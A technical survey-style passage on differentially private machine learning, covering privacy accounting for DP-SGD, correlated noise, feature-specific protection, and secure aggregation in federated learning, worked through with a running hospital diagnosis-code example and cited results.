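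They also suggest shrinking the noisy results as a post-processing step. If the typical size of the true values is w and the noise has standard deviation s, multiplying each result by w²/(w² + s²) reduces the average error. For the hospital, with 20 patients on every code, the typical error would fall from 16.7 to about 12.8. As with the projection described earlier, the drawback is that results for rare codes are pulled toward zero.

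### Adding up thousands of steps

Training releases a noisy gradient at every step, and the privacy losses accumulate. The simplest rule adds the epsilons, so 100 steps at 0.1 each give a total of 10. A better rule accounts for the losses at different steps partly cancelling, and gives a total of about 5.9 for the same steps, with an added delta of 0.00001. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) describes this better rule before improving on it. The simple rule and this better one use only each step's epsilon and delta. The hospital also knows that its noise is Gaussian and that it samples 1% of patients, so it can calculate a much lower total.

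Rényi accounting summarises each step by an average instead of a worst case:

1. Choose a number α above 1, called the order. Take the ratio of the output's probability density with the patient to its density without, raise it to the power α, and average over the outputs that occur without the patient.
2. Take the logarithm and divide by α − 1. For the hospital's training run (a multiplier of 4 and a 1% sample), the result at α = 18 is about 0.0000587.
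3. Multiply by the number of steps. Over 10,000 steps the total is 0.587.
4. Convert the total into an epsilon for the chosen delta. At α = 18 the conversion adds 0.45, which gives 1.04.
5. Repeat for other orders and keep the lowest epsilon.

The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues, an early form of this method, gave 1.26 for the same run because its conversion was looser.

An average discards information, but privacy-loss-distribution accounting keeps the whole distribution of the loss at one step. The losses of successive steps add up, so the distribution of the total is the one-step distribution combined with itself 10,000 times. Software stores the distribution on a fine grid, combines the copies with a fast Fourier transform, and computes the delta for any epsilon. Gopi and colleagues made this much faster and calculated nearly equal upper and lower limits on the true epsilon.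 They also showed that a popular shortcut, which treats the total loss as exactly normal, can give an epsilon that is too low. *Connect the Dots* (2022) adds that the full distribution works even for mechanisms whose privacy loss has no finite moments, where Rényi accounting can't be used.

| Accounting for 10,000 steps with a 1% sample | Epsilon at a multiplier of 4 | Multiplier needed for epsilon = 1 |
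|---|---|---|
| Moments accountant | 1.26 | 5.0 |
| Rényi with a newer conversion | 1.04 | 4.1 |
| Privacy loss distribution | 0.95 | 3.8 |

The run that seemed slightly over the hospital's privacy budget was therefore within it. The hospital could also use the difference to train for longer. At a noise multiplier of 4 and an epsilon of 1, the moments accountant allows about 6,400 steps and the full distribution about 11,000. Epsilon grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so a slightly tighter bound on epsilon allows many more steps. Gopi and colleagues note that cutting epsilon from 2 to 1 can allow four times as many passes over the data within the same budget.

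*Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) shows that a Rényi bound can be tighter than full-distribution accounting, which had seemed always to be the better method, when batches have a fixed size and neighbouring tables differ by a replaced record. Every accountant assumes a worst-case pair of output distributions. The full-distribution method needs a pair that is worst for every epsilon at once, which in this setting means splicing two different pairs together. A Rényi bound needs a pair that is worst for only one order, so it can use a milder one, and the advantage grows with the number of steps. For the hospital's sampling rate and a multiplier of 4, Bok's many-step formulas give an epsilon of about 2.4 by the new Rényi bound and 2.6 by the full distribution. Both are far above 0.95 because a replacement changes the sum by up to 2C instead of C. The improvement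 doesn't hold in all settings, and it is a few percent here.

Better analysis can recover more accuracy when the old analysis forced a worse algorithm. In federated learning, hospitals that wanted to protect individual patients with the low noise of distributed differential privacy had to contact the server after every training step, because taking several local steps appeared to multiply the sensitivity. *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Heikkilä, 2024) showed that, under some assumptions, the privacy analysis of each local step can include the noise from all the participants, even though they combine their updates only once per round. With few rounds of communication, this raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points on pictures of clothing, and by about 4 on both a set of small photographs and US income data. Most of the analysis assumes an ideal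 trusted aggregator.

### Larger batches

Sampling protects patients, since one who isn't drawn can't affect that step. A smaller sample therefore needs a smaller multiplier. But a gradient estimated from 1% of the patients has to be scaled up 100 times to stand for the whole table, and the noise is scaled up with it. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, studied the multiplier divided by the sampling rate, which measures the noise that actually reaches the model. For the hospital with epsilon = 1 and C = 1, the noise on the estimated sum of all 10,000 gradients is:

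| Number of steps | 1% of patients at each step | All patients at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 380 | 373 |

For a single step, sampling makes the result much less accurate. Over many steps its two effects cancel, and Räisä and colleagues proved that in the limit the sampling rate makes no difference to the effective noise. In their numerical tests, the effective noise fell steadily as batches grew and was lowest when the batch was the full table. Larger batches still help even when the two effects cancel, because a random sample doesn't represent the table exactly. For example, a code with 10 patients is missing from about nine in ten of the hospital's 100-patient batches. Räisä and colleagues conclude that sampling saves computing time but doesn't improve accuracy.

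Engineers usually fix the number of passes over the data instead of the number of steps, and then the noise per step falls quickly. For 100 passes at epsilon = 1:

| Batch size | Steps | Noise multiplier | Noise on each weight's average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 3.8 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 11.8 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 37.3 | 0.0037 |

The last row looks ten times better than the first, but it has a hundredth as many steps. If the gradient stayed the same, every row would have almost the same ratio of noise to signal when summed over all its steps. The privacy budget roughly fixes how much the hospital can learn in total, and the batch size determines how that total is divided among steps. Once every step uses all 10,000 patients, only more patients, fewer steps or a larger epsilon can reduce the noise.

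### Noise that partly cancels

DP-SGD adds fresh noise at every step, and the errors accumulate in the model's weights because these depend on the running total of the gradients. The hospital can make that total more accurate by subtracting part of the previous step's noise each time. The general method is called matrix factorisation because a matrix lists how much of each earlier step's noise to subtract.

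Suppose each step adds a new noise draw and subtracts 90% of the previous one. After 1,000 steps, the total contains all of the last draw but only a tenth of each earlier one, so the total noise is about 3.3 times a single draw, compared with √1,000, or 31.6, times for independent draws. However, anyone who sees the noisy gradients can undo the subtraction, and the reconstructed values then contain a patient's gradient at full strength in one step, at 0.9 in the next, at 0.81 in the one after and so on. This raises the sensitivity from 1 to 2.29, so every draw has to be 2.29 times as large. The total noise is then 7.6 times the original draw, about a quarter of what independent noise gives.

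That example assumes that each patient takes part in only one step. The advantage is smaller when training makes repeated passes over the data, or when the comparison is with DP-SGD on random samples, which already benefits from the sampling. Combining sampling with correlated noise also makes the privacy accounting difficult. Some methods estimate delta by simulation, and according to *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026), verifying a delta of 10⁻⁸ that way takes 100,000 times as much computation as verifying 10⁻³.

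Memory used to be a further obstacle, since early versions for repeated passes stored one noise vector for every training step. *DP-λCGD* (2026) uses only the previous step's noise and needs almost no more memory than DP-SGD. Kalinin, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Square Roots*, extend it to longer windows, regenerating old noise from the saved state of the random number generator. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, with batches of 512 and a window of 64 steps. Test accuracy, averaged over three runs, was:

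| Epsilon | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.3% | 48.6% |
| 1 | 53.6% | 54.1% |
| 2 | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 68.5% |

At an epsilon of 8, the gain is 4 points. At the hospital's epsilon of 1, it is half a point, well within the margin of error of nearly 2 points either way. On film reviews, all the methods performed about equally. Small gains like these often don't hold up on other datasets or models. When Bao and Bindschaedler re-ran 11 recent techniques for private training on image tasks, all 11 matched their published results, but only 7 achieved the full claimed improvement when the dataset or model changed.

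### Noise that differs by feature

Suppose the hospital also publishes the total number of days its patients spent in hospital, counting at most 100 days per patient. If it adds this total as one more column alongside the codes, the L2 sensitivity jumps from 4.47 to about 100, and every code's count gets noise of 373 patients. Measuring the days in units of 100 before adding noise brings the noise on each code's count back to 17 patients. The total for days then has noise of about 1,700, which is tolerable if the patients spent 100,000 days in hospital altogether. Every column keeps the full guarantee, because the hospital has only divided the same budget differently.

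Calibrating the noise to each code's sensitivity gains nothing, because the codes' counts all have the same sensitivity. The hospital can reduce the noise on particular codes only by lowering the protection on others.

The most drastic version protects only the outcome. Under label differential privacy, neighbouring tables differ only in one patient's label, which here is whether they were readmitted, and the attacker may know every feature. The hospital can randomise the labels once and then train without further noise. With epsilon = 1, each label has a 73% chance of staying correct. If about half the patients were readmitted, the 10,000 noisy labels are roughly as informative as 2,100 true ones. Codes that no patient has receive no noise, because their gradients stay at exactly zero. But the guarantee doesn't hide diagnoses, which most patients would want hidden.

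*Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (Chua, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studies an intermediate setting, where the attacker knows some features and the guarantee covers the others and the label. The method spends part of epsilon on randomising the labels, uses them to train on the known features, and then trains the whole model with DP-SGD. It beat both DP-SGD alone and randomised labels alone over a wide range of privacy budgets on three advertising datasets. The advantage was larger at an epsilon of 3 or more, because randomised labels deteriorate quickly below that. On the two public datasets, the researchers chose the sensitive features arbitrarily because the features' meanings are secret.

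Suppose 100 of the hospital's 10,000 published counts are for sensitive codes, and each patient has at most two of those codes. Replacing one patient's sensitive codes changes at most four counts, so the noise on each sensitive count is about 7.5 patients, compared with 24 when any of the patient's codes can be replaced. The other 9,900 counts need no noise. For model training, *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* similarly splits the loss into a public and a private part and scales the noise to the largest gradient of the private part.

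Public features can reveal private ones. A code for monitoring HIV medication reveals the HIV diagnosis even if the hospital protects the diagnosis code perfectly. *Integrating Feature Correlation in Differential Privacy with Applications in DP-ERM* (2026) proposes a guarantee called CorrDP that accounts for this. Changing a sensitive feature can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, as in ordinary differential privacy. For a change in any other feature, the limit is e^(ε/t), where t runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much that change shifts the probabilities of the sensitive features. With ε = 1 and t = 1/3, the limit is e³, or about 20, instead of 2.7. A feature unrelated to the sensitive ones has t = 0 and no protection.

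Under some conditions, the paper's private training has an error smaller by a factor of √(d/d_s), where d_s is the number of sensitive features. With 100 sensitive codes out of 10,000, the error is 10 times smaller. However, the training result treats the labels as public, so it wouldn't protect whether a patient was readmitted. The gain also depends on the correlations being weak. In a table this wide, a patient's other codes together may nearly determine the sensitive ones, in which case t is close to 1 and the method would recover little accuracy.

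### Constants and the number of features

For one Gaussian release under full differential privacy, the exact condition gives the smallest noise multiplier that meets the guarantee, so better calibration can't recover any more accuracy. Lowering the multiplier from 4.84 to 3.73 improves the accuracy of the hospital's published shares as much as adding 3,000 patients would. It reduces the total length of the noise as much as dropping about 4,100 of the 10,000 codes would.

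The gain in training is similar. With 100-patient batches and C = 1, the length of the noise at each step falls from about 500 under the moments accountant to 380, but the sum of the clipped gradients still can't be longer than 100. Correlating the noise doesn't remove the dependence on dimension either, because the error formula of Kalinin and colleagues has a factor of √d that the choice of correlations doesn't affect. If the hospital moved from 10,000 codes to a million, the noise at each step would be about 3,800 long even with the best accounting, more than seven times its length for 10,000 codes with the loosest accounting.

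## How much accuracy does secure aggregation cost?

Secure aggregation does not reduce accuracy when the clients send whole numbers and the modulus m is larger than their sum. If 10,000 patients' phones each send a 0 or a 1 for every diagnosis code, no count can exceed 10,000. A modulus of 16,384, or 14 bits per code, is large enough for the server to get every count exactly.

Secure aggregation makes each phone's message longer. A phone has to send a masked number for each of the 10,000 codes, which takes about 17 kilobytes, while a plain list of 20 diagnoses would take only 35 bytes. In *The communication cost of security and privacy in federated frequency estimation*, Chen, Özgür and colleagues (2022) studied n people who each hold one item from a list of d. Sending one masked count per item takes about d·log n bits per person, and they prove that a secure method needs on the order of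 n·log d bits per person. The hospital has as many patients as codes, so these two amounts are equal and a more efficient method would save little.

However, exact counts don't provide differential privacy. Accuracy begins to fall when the phones add noise or send gradients, which aren't whole numbers.

### Noise in whole numbers

The masks work only on whole numbers, so the noise must be whole too. The discrete Gaussian distribution produces only whole numbers, with probabilities proportional to the height of the bell curve. With exact calibration, the hospital needs noise with a standard deviation of 16.7 patients on each code, so each of the 10,000 phones has to add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.167. But a discrete Gaussian that narrow produces a value other than 0 only about three times in 100 million draws, so nearly all the published counts would be exact.

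The phones can fix this by counting in tenths of a patient. Each diagnosis then counts as 10, and each noise share has a standard deviation of 1.67. The sum of several discrete Gaussians isn't exactly a discrete Gaussian, but Kairouz and colleagues prove that it is extremely close to one. For the sum of two draws with a variance of 3 each, the probabilities differ from a discrete Gaussian's by less than one part in a trillion. The largest possible count is now 100,000, so the phones need 17 bits per code instead of 14. The result is about as accurate as a trusted curator's. *Distributed HDMM* (2025), which describes a system for answering many statistical queries without a trusted curator, likewise finds that the extra privacy loss from discrete noise nearly disappears when the scaling factor is large enough.

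### Sending a gradient

Gradients need more preparation. Take the readmitted patient whose clipped gradient has 20 entries of −0.22 and a length of 1. In the protocol of Kairouz and colleagues, the phone and the server do the following:

1. The phone clips the gradient to a length of at most c and divides it by a grid spacing γ. With c = 1 and γ = 0.002, the 20 entries become about −112.
2. It pads the 10,000 entries with zeros to 16,384, the next power of two, because the usual version of the next step requires one.
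3. It rotates the gradient by flipping the signs of random entries and multiplying by a Walsh-Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d. All the phones use the same random signs, which needn't be secret. The gradient keeps its length, but it now has 16,384 entries with a typical size of about 4.
4. It rounds each entry at random to one of the two nearest whole numbers, so that the result is right on average. An entry of 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30% and 42 otherwise. If the rounded gradient is too long, the phone rounds again.
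5. It adds its share of discrete Gaussian noise, reduces every entry modulo m, and sends the result through secure aggregation.
6. The server receives the sum modulo m, reads values above m/2 as negative numbers, reverses the rotation and multiplies by γ.

The server's sum contains the privacy noise that a trusted curator would also have to add, plus errors from rounding and from sums that exceed the modulus. Kairouz and colleagues prove that, with a large enough modulus, the total squared error is within a constant factor of the curator's.

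### Why sparse gradients need the rotation

Suppose 1,000 phones all send gradients of length 1 that point along the same code. The gradients sum to 1,000 for that code and 0 for every other code. Every coordinate uses the same modulus, so each one needs enough room for a sum of 1,000. After the rotation, the sum has a magnitude of 7.8 on each of the 16,384 coordinates. The range can therefore be 128 times smaller, which saves seven bits per coordinate.

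The rotation also increases the rounding error, because it turns 20 non-zero entries into thousands. Zero is already a whole number, so rounding doesn't change it. Without the rotation, rounding would add at most γ²/4 to the expected squared length for each non-zero entry, or 5γ² for 20 entries. With the rotation, almost every entry is a fraction, so rounding can add up to γ²/4 for each of the 16,384 coordinates, or 4,096γ². Apart from the padding, the rotation doesn't make the message longer, because the masks make every coordinate look random and the phone has to send all of them anyway.

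A longer gradient has more influence on the sum, so the phones have to add more noise. Instead of c, the sensitivity is Δ, where

Δ² = c² + γ²d/4 + √(2 ln(1/β)) · γ · (c + γ√d/2),

or (c + γ√d)² if that is smaller. Here d includes the padding, and β is the largest share of rounding attempts that the phone may reject for being too long. Rejecting more attempts keeps Δ smaller but introduces a slight bias. In most of their experiments, Kairouz and colleagues set β to about 0.61, which makes the square root in the middle equal to 1. With c = 1, the sensitivity is:

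| Grid spacing γ | 10,000 codes | 1,000,000 codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.003 | 1.12 |
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 51 |

The noise on every weight grows by the same factor. A spacing of 0.01 increases the hospital's noise by 19% with 10,000 codes and makes it about five times as large with a million.

### How many bits are enough

A very fine grid would avoid this problem, but it makes the whole numbers larger, and sums that are too large wrap around. With 12 bits, the server can read only sums from −2,047 to 2,048. A true sum of 2,100 becomes −1,996, which is off by the modulus of 4,096. Reversing the rotation then spreads this error over all the weights, changing each by about 32 grid units in the hospital's case.

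Kairouz and colleagues choose γ so that the range covers a set number of standard deviations of the sum. Suppose the hospital trains on batches of 100 phones with a noise multiplier of 4 and c = 1. Compared with a trusted curator's noise, the total error is longer by roughly:

| Bits per coordinate | Range covers 3 standard deviations | Range covers 4 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 63% | No grid works |
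| 12 | 13% | 17% |
| 14 | 5% | 1% |
| 16 | 4% | 0.2% |

With 12 bits, most of the extra error comes from the coarse grid, so the narrower range is better. With 14 bits or more, most of it comes from wrap-around, so the wider range is better. Kairouz and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments.

At 11 bits, the wider range is impossible. Making the grid coarser extends the range in proportion to γ, but it also lengthens the rounded gradients, so the phones have to add more noise, and the noise needs a still wider range. A workable γ exists only if the modulus is larger than about

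(standard deviations covered) × (noise multiplier) × √d.

For the hospital, this is 4 × 4 × 128 = 2,048, or exactly 11 bits. Each time the number of weights quadruples, the phones need one more bit per weight.

### The test on Stack Overflow

One of Kairouz and colleagues' experiments resembles the hospital's problem. They trained a logistic regression to predict the tags on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, from the words in each sentence. The input is a bag of words, a list of 10,000 entries, nearly all zero, that records which words occur. The model predicts 500 tags, so it has 10,000 × 500 weights plus 500 intercepts, a total of 5,000,500. Padding each message to the next power of two, 8,388,608, makes it 68% longer.

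The data came from 342,477 users. In each of 1,500 rounds, 60 users trained the model on their own sentences and each sent an update clipped to a length of 2. The privacy guarantee covers everything a user wrote. Kairouz and colleagues compared the protocol with ordinary Gaussian noise added by a trusted server, using recall at 5, the share of correct tags among the model's top five guesses.

With 12 bits per weight, only the run with an epsilon of 15 converged, probably because of the rule above. The square root of 8,388,608 is about 2,900, so a range of three standard deviations fits into 12 bits only if the noise multiplier is below about 0.47. Noise that low requires a large epsilon. With enough bits, the protocol matched the trusted server.

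The difficulty comes from the 500 outputs as well as the 10,000 input words, because the number of weights is the product of the two. The hospital's model predicts one outcome, so it needs only 16,384 weights after padding and can use four or five fewer bits at the same noise multiplier.

The other experiments support the same conclusion:

- In tests that averaged random vectors, 16 bits per coordinate nearly matched the Gaussian mechanism with exact calibration.
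- A model with about a million weights learned to recognise handwritten characters from 3,400 writers, with 100 of them in each round. It matched central noise except for a slight gap at an epsilon of 3 with the widest range. Kairouz and colleagues blame this gap on a looser formula for the privacy benefit of sampling, which made the protocol add more noise than it needed.
- A model with about 4 million weights predicted the next word in Stack Overflow sentences. With 1,000 users per round and 18 bits, it performed as well as central noise at all the noise levels they tried.

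### Other kinds of discrete noise

*The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu, 2021) uses the difference between two random counts from a Poisson distribution as noise. Sums of this noise have exactly the same kind of distribution, however small each phone's share is, so the hospital's phones wouldn't need to count in tenths of a patient. In theory and experiments, the trade-off between privacy and accuracy matches that of continuous Gaussian noise, even at low precision.

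*The Poisson binomial mechanism for secure and private federated learning* (Chen, Özgür and Kairouz, 2022) avoids wrap-around altogether. Each phone in effect tosses a fixed number of coins, with the odds of heads set by its private value, and sends the number of heads. If 100 phones toss 15 coins each, the sum can't exceed 1,500, so 11 bits are always enough. The estimate is unbiased, and the message gets shorter as epsilon gets smaller.

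Not every good noise distribution can be split among phones. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) presents a mechanism that protects against attacks exploiting how computers round continuous noise, and that needs fewer random bits than the discrete Gaussian. But its noise isn't additive, so combining it with secure aggregation is a problem for future work. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) instead draws the noise inside a secure computation, as whole numbers on a fixed grid. General secure computation takes far more resources than secure aggregation, which only adds numbers.

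### The least a phone can send

Even with a better protocol, each client needs to send a minimum number of bits to match the best accuracy under central differential privacy. *The Fundamental Price of Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Chen, Choquette Choo and colleagues, 2022) shows that this minimum is n²ε² or d, whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the hospital's list of counts, n²ε² is 100 million, which is larger than d, so the minimum is d.

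Chen, Choquette-Choo and Kairouz prove a more detailed worst-case lower bound, of order d·log(n²ε²/d), in *Communication Efficient Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation and Differential Privacy*. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 13 bits per code for the hospital, so the 17 bits in the example above are not far from the minimum.

In small batches, though, the noise hides so much detail that a phone could send a heavily compressed update without losing much more accuracy. For a model with a million weights, a batch of 100 phones and an epsilon of 1, n²ε² is only 10,000, or one bit for every hundred weights. The protocol of Kairouz and colleagues still sends a number for every weight, and they leave open whether its modulus is as small as possible.

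### When phones drop out

If a phone loses its connection before sending its message, its share of the noise is missing. Suppose the hospital plans for an epsilon of 1 on its list of counts. If 20% of the phones drop out, epsilon rises to about 1.13, and if half drop out, it rises to about 1.5. The server could add the missing noise afterwards, but this protects patients only from people who see the published list, because the server has already seen the less noisy counts.

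Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Dordis*, measured the effect on training. They had 100 simulated clients train image classifiers, 16 in each round, and copied the clients' availability from records of real phones. A planned epsilon of 6 became 8.6 on one set of images and 7.9 on another. Stopping when the budget ran out kept the guarantee, but it left the models 19–29% less accurate than non-private training. (Some of that gap is the ordinary cost of differential privacy.)

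The cautious solution is for each phone to add more noise. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) suggests adding enough to meet the privacy target even with the fewest phones that secure aggregation can work with. Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol still works if up to a third of the phones drop out, so each phone has to add noise with 1.5 times the variance. If none drop out, the standard deviation of the total noise is 22% higher than it needs to be. Guessing the dropout rate is also risky. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, planning for 50% dropout worked almost perfectly on one set of images but reduced accuracy by 16% on the other.

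Jiang and colleagues propose adding too much noise and then removing the excess. Each phone adds several pieces of noise, each generated from a short random seed. Once the server knows how many phones have dropped out, the remaining phones send it the seeds of the pieces that aren't needed, and the server regenerates and subtracts those pieces. This leaves exactly the planned amount of noise, and each seed takes only about 20 bytes even if the model has millions of weights.

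### What an untrusted server rules out

Secure aggregation can match the accuracy of central noise without matching its privacy. The epsilons that Kairouz and colleagues report for training assume that nobody knows which users took part in each round. The server usually does know, because it contacts them, so those epsilons hold only against people who see just the finished model. For the hospital's training run, with 10,000 steps, a 1% sample and a noise multiplier of 4, epsilon is 0.95 if the sampling is secret and about 13 against a server that knows which 100 steps a phone joined.

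The clients could do the sampling themselves. In *Counting on Dummies* (2026), each client decides at random which batches to join, and the clients also generate the noise shares and some dummy entries. Besides secure aggregation, this requires an anonymisation layer so that the server can't identify who sent each message.

Other clients may also be a threat. A curious client can subtract its own noise share from the total, so the other clients have to provide all the required noise, as Heikkilä points out. This makes almost no difference with 10,000 phones, but with three clinics it raises the total noise by 22%. Dishonest clients might add no noise. Stevens, Skalka and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, assume that most clients are honest and accept the weaker guarantee that remains if half the noise variance is missing. They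 achieved accuracy close to that of central training on two standard image datasets.

Without a trusted server, the hospital also can't use the simplest method of adding noise that partly cancels between steps. Someone has to remember the previous step's noise to subtract part of it, but different phones take part in each step and the server mustn't see the noise. *Secure Stateful Aggregation* (Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google's keyboard already uses such correlated noise to train next-word prediction models, but relies on a trusted server.

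Ball and colleagues propose a protocol in which the server stores encrypted sums from earlier steps and can decrypt only the noisy combinations that training needs. Each group of phones passes shares of the secret key to the next group. The method works only if the correlations span a limited number of steps, because a slightly more accurate kind doesn't combine well with rounding to whole numbers. The security proof also assumes that all clients follow the protocol, though they may try to learn from the messages they receive.

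## Can secure aggregation exploit sparse updates?

A patient's 20 diagnoses take 280 bits to send as a plain list. Secure aggregation takes 140,000 bits because the phone sends a masked 14-bit number for each of the 10,000 possible diagnosis codes, even though nearly all of the underlying values are zero.

A phone can't leave the zeros out of its update. Suppose phones A and B share a mask of 11 for a diagnosis code. A adds the mask to its value and B subtracts it. If B skips the code because its owner doesn't have that diagnosis, A's 11 stays in the total. The server could remove it only by learning the mask, which would also let it read A's value. The positions of the nonzero entries are private too, because in a yes/no record they show which diagnoses the owner has.

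Neural network updates are usually dense, but engineers often shorten them with top-K sparsification, in which each client sends only the K largest entries of its update. In *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, Ergün, Sami and Güler (2021) measured how often clients would choose the same entries. Thirty clients trained a classifier of handwritten digits, and each kept the largest 10% of its entries. Any two clients' choices overlapped by about 30% at first and by about 10% later, the overlap expected from random choices. Pairwise masks cancel only where both clients send the same entry, so most masks would not cancel.

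### What an upload limit costs

Long messages reduce accuracy when phones' uploads are limited. Suppose the limit is 14,000 bits, a tenth of what the hospital's list of counts needs. Coarser rounding can't shorten the message enough, because meeting the limit would leave 1.4 bits per code, and the training example needed about 11.

Each phone could instead report on a random tenth of the codes, and the server could multiply the totals by ten. A phone would then report an average of 2 of its owner's 20 diagnoses. For a code with 10 patients, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 9.5 patients even without privacy noise.

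If the hospital publishes its counts every month, each phone could also save up its privacy allowance and take part one month in ten. The server would multiply the totals from about 1,000 phones by ten, and the privacy noise on each count would rise from 17 patients to 167.

### Random codes that pairs of phones share

SparseSecAgg, the protocol of Ergün and colleagues, keeps the masks cancelling by letting each pair of phones choose codes together. With 100 phones and a target of 10% of the codes, it works like this:

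1. Each pair derives a mask and a random subset of codes from a shared secret. A code enters a pair's subset with a probability of 0.1/99.
2. A phone sends every code that appears in at least one of its 99 subsets, which comes to about 9.5% of the codes. For each code, it applies only the masks of the pairs that chose it. The other phone in each pair sends the same code, so the masks cancel.
3. The phone tells the server which codes it is sending, at one bit per code. The choice is random, so it reveals nothing about the diagnoses.

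For a small classifier of colour photographs, the upload per round fell from 0.66 to about 0.08 megabytes. Training needed only a few more rounds, so the total traffic to reach 55% accuracy fell by a factor of 7.8. The traffic to reach 97% accuracy on handwritten digits fell by a factor of 17.9. These tests did not use differential privacy.

The saving weakens the protection because fewer people contribute to each total. If 30 of the 100 phones drop out and a third collude with the server, the formula gives about 4 honest phones per total, compared with 47 under ordinary secure aggregation. Sometimes a total includes only one honest phone. When each phone sent about 20% of its entries, the server could single out 0.07% of the honest phones' parameters.

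### Agreeing on the largest entries

A random subset of entries misses most of a sparse record, so clients could instead agree on the most important entries. *Efficient Sparse Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Beguier, Andreux and Tramel, 2020) describes such a protocol for groups of fewer than about ten hospitals. The hospitals securely compute the union of the positions of their largest updates, then add up their updates at those positions only. To reduce communication further, each hospital sends only the sign of each chosen entry and one scaling factor for its whole update. On two image datasets, accuracy was similar to that of uncompressed training without secure aggregation.

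If 100 phones each have 20 active codes, their union holds at most 2,000 codes, so a masked vector over it is at most a fifth of the full length. With all 10,000 phones, the union includes every code that any patient has. The servers learn nothing, but every client learns the union. The union would include a code that only one patient has, and sparse histograms need a threshold to prevent this leak.

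*FedREP* (Yang, Wang and Li, 2023) uses a single server, which collects each client's chosen positions and broadcasts their union. To obscure the positions, each client replaces some of them with random ones. If a phone replaces half of its 20 codes, the server still receives 20 codes from a known phone, about 10 of which are real diagnoses. Replacing more codes hides the diagnoses better, but Yang and colleagues note that it can reduce the model's accuracy.

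### How short a secure message can be

Chen and colleagues proved that exact secure counts require each person to send at least about n·log d bits, where n is the number of people and d is the number of items. This minimum matters most when n is far smaller than d. For 100 people and a million items, it is roughly 2,000 bits per person, compared with 20 bits to name one item without security and 7 million bits to send a masked number for every item.

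The lower bound follows from how secure aggregation handles dropouts. The server must learn the exact total if enough people stay, and nothing if too many drop out. At the threshold, one extra message takes the server from no information to the exact total, so that message must carry as much information as the total does. The total can be almost any collection of n items, which takes about n·log d bits to describe. Since anybody's message could be the extra one, each person must send about that many bits, enough to describe everyone's items.

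A matching scheme exists, but it requires too much computation to be practical. Each phone sends masked answers to a series of questions of the form "is your item in this random subset?" The totals uniquely determine the counts, but recovering the counts means searching through as many as dⁿ possibilities, or 10⁶⁰⁰ in the example. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a faster method can use as few bits.

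Differential privacy allows shorter messages because the server needs only an approximate total. One practical scheme uses a count sketch. A public hash function assigns every item to one of w buckets with a random sign, each phone sends its masked and noisy bucket values, and the server estimates an item's count from the total in its bucket. Using several hash functions limits the error from items that share a bucket. Up to logarithmic factors, the scheme matches both the accuracy of a trusted server and the smallest possible upload, which gets smaller as epsilon decreases.

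Collisions limit how much this helps the hospital. The guaranteed error is on the order of the total number of ones divided by the number of buckets, w. With 200,000 diagnoses and 1,000 buckets, the error is about 200 patients, ten times the average count. Reducing it to 17, the level of the privacy noise, would take about 12,000 buckets, more than the number of codes. A batch of 100 phones has only 2,000 diagnoses, so the same 1,000 buckets give an error of about 2.

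In Chen and colleagues' experiments, with 100,000 possible items and an epsilon of 1, the sketch was much more accurate than having each person randomise their own item. But the upload per person was fixed, and the error didn't always fall as more people joined.

*Federated Heavy Hitter Recovery under Linear Sketching* (2023) proves that count sketches are not the best choice under secure summation if the hospital only wants its most common codes. In the paper's own method, each client sends a random sample of its items, encoded in a table from which the server can extract them. This achieves the best possible trade-off between accuracy and upload size. Common codes survive the sampling, but rare ones become harder to find.

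### Splitting a message between two servers

Two servers that don't collude can hide the positions of the nonzero values without masking every zero. In Prio, a system of this type, a phone splits its vector into two random-looking shares that add up to the true values, and each server adds up the shares it receives. One share can come from a short random seed, but the other still has a number for every coordinate.

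*PREAMBLE* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) shortens the second share for vectors whose non-zero entries fall into a few blocks of neighbouring coordinates. Each server grows a tree of random seeds that ends in one seed per block. For an all-zero block, the two servers get identical seeds, so the numbers they generate cancel. For a non-zero block, the seeds differ, and the phone supplies a correction that turns the difference between the generated numbers into the true values. Each server sees only random-looking seeds and corrections, so neither can identify the non-zero blocks.

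The hospital's records are already sparse, so they lose no information this way. The servers have to add the privacy noise, because if each phone added a share of it, that share would cover all 10,000 codes and make the zeros nonzero.

### How sampling raises the sensitivity

Updates from large neural networks aren't naturally sparse, so a phone has to drop some coordinates to make them sparse. Suppose it sends a random tenth of the coordinates of a gradient of length 1, multiplied by ten to keep the total right on average. If all of the gradient's length lies on the coordinates sent, the result has length 10. The sensitivity grows in inverse proportion to the fraction kept, and the noise grows with it.

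Spreading the gradient evenly first, with the rotation described earlier, reduces the extra noise needed. A tenth of the coordinates then holds a tenth of the squared length, so the part sent has a length of 0.32 before scaling and 3.2 after it, and the noise still has to more than triple.

Asi and colleagues recover most of the rest by keeping the choice of blocks secret. A server that can't see which blocks a phone sampled can't determine which totals the patient influenced, so random sampling protects the patient the same way secret batches do in DP-SGD. This argument doesn't apply to SparseSecAgg, because its server sees the positions.

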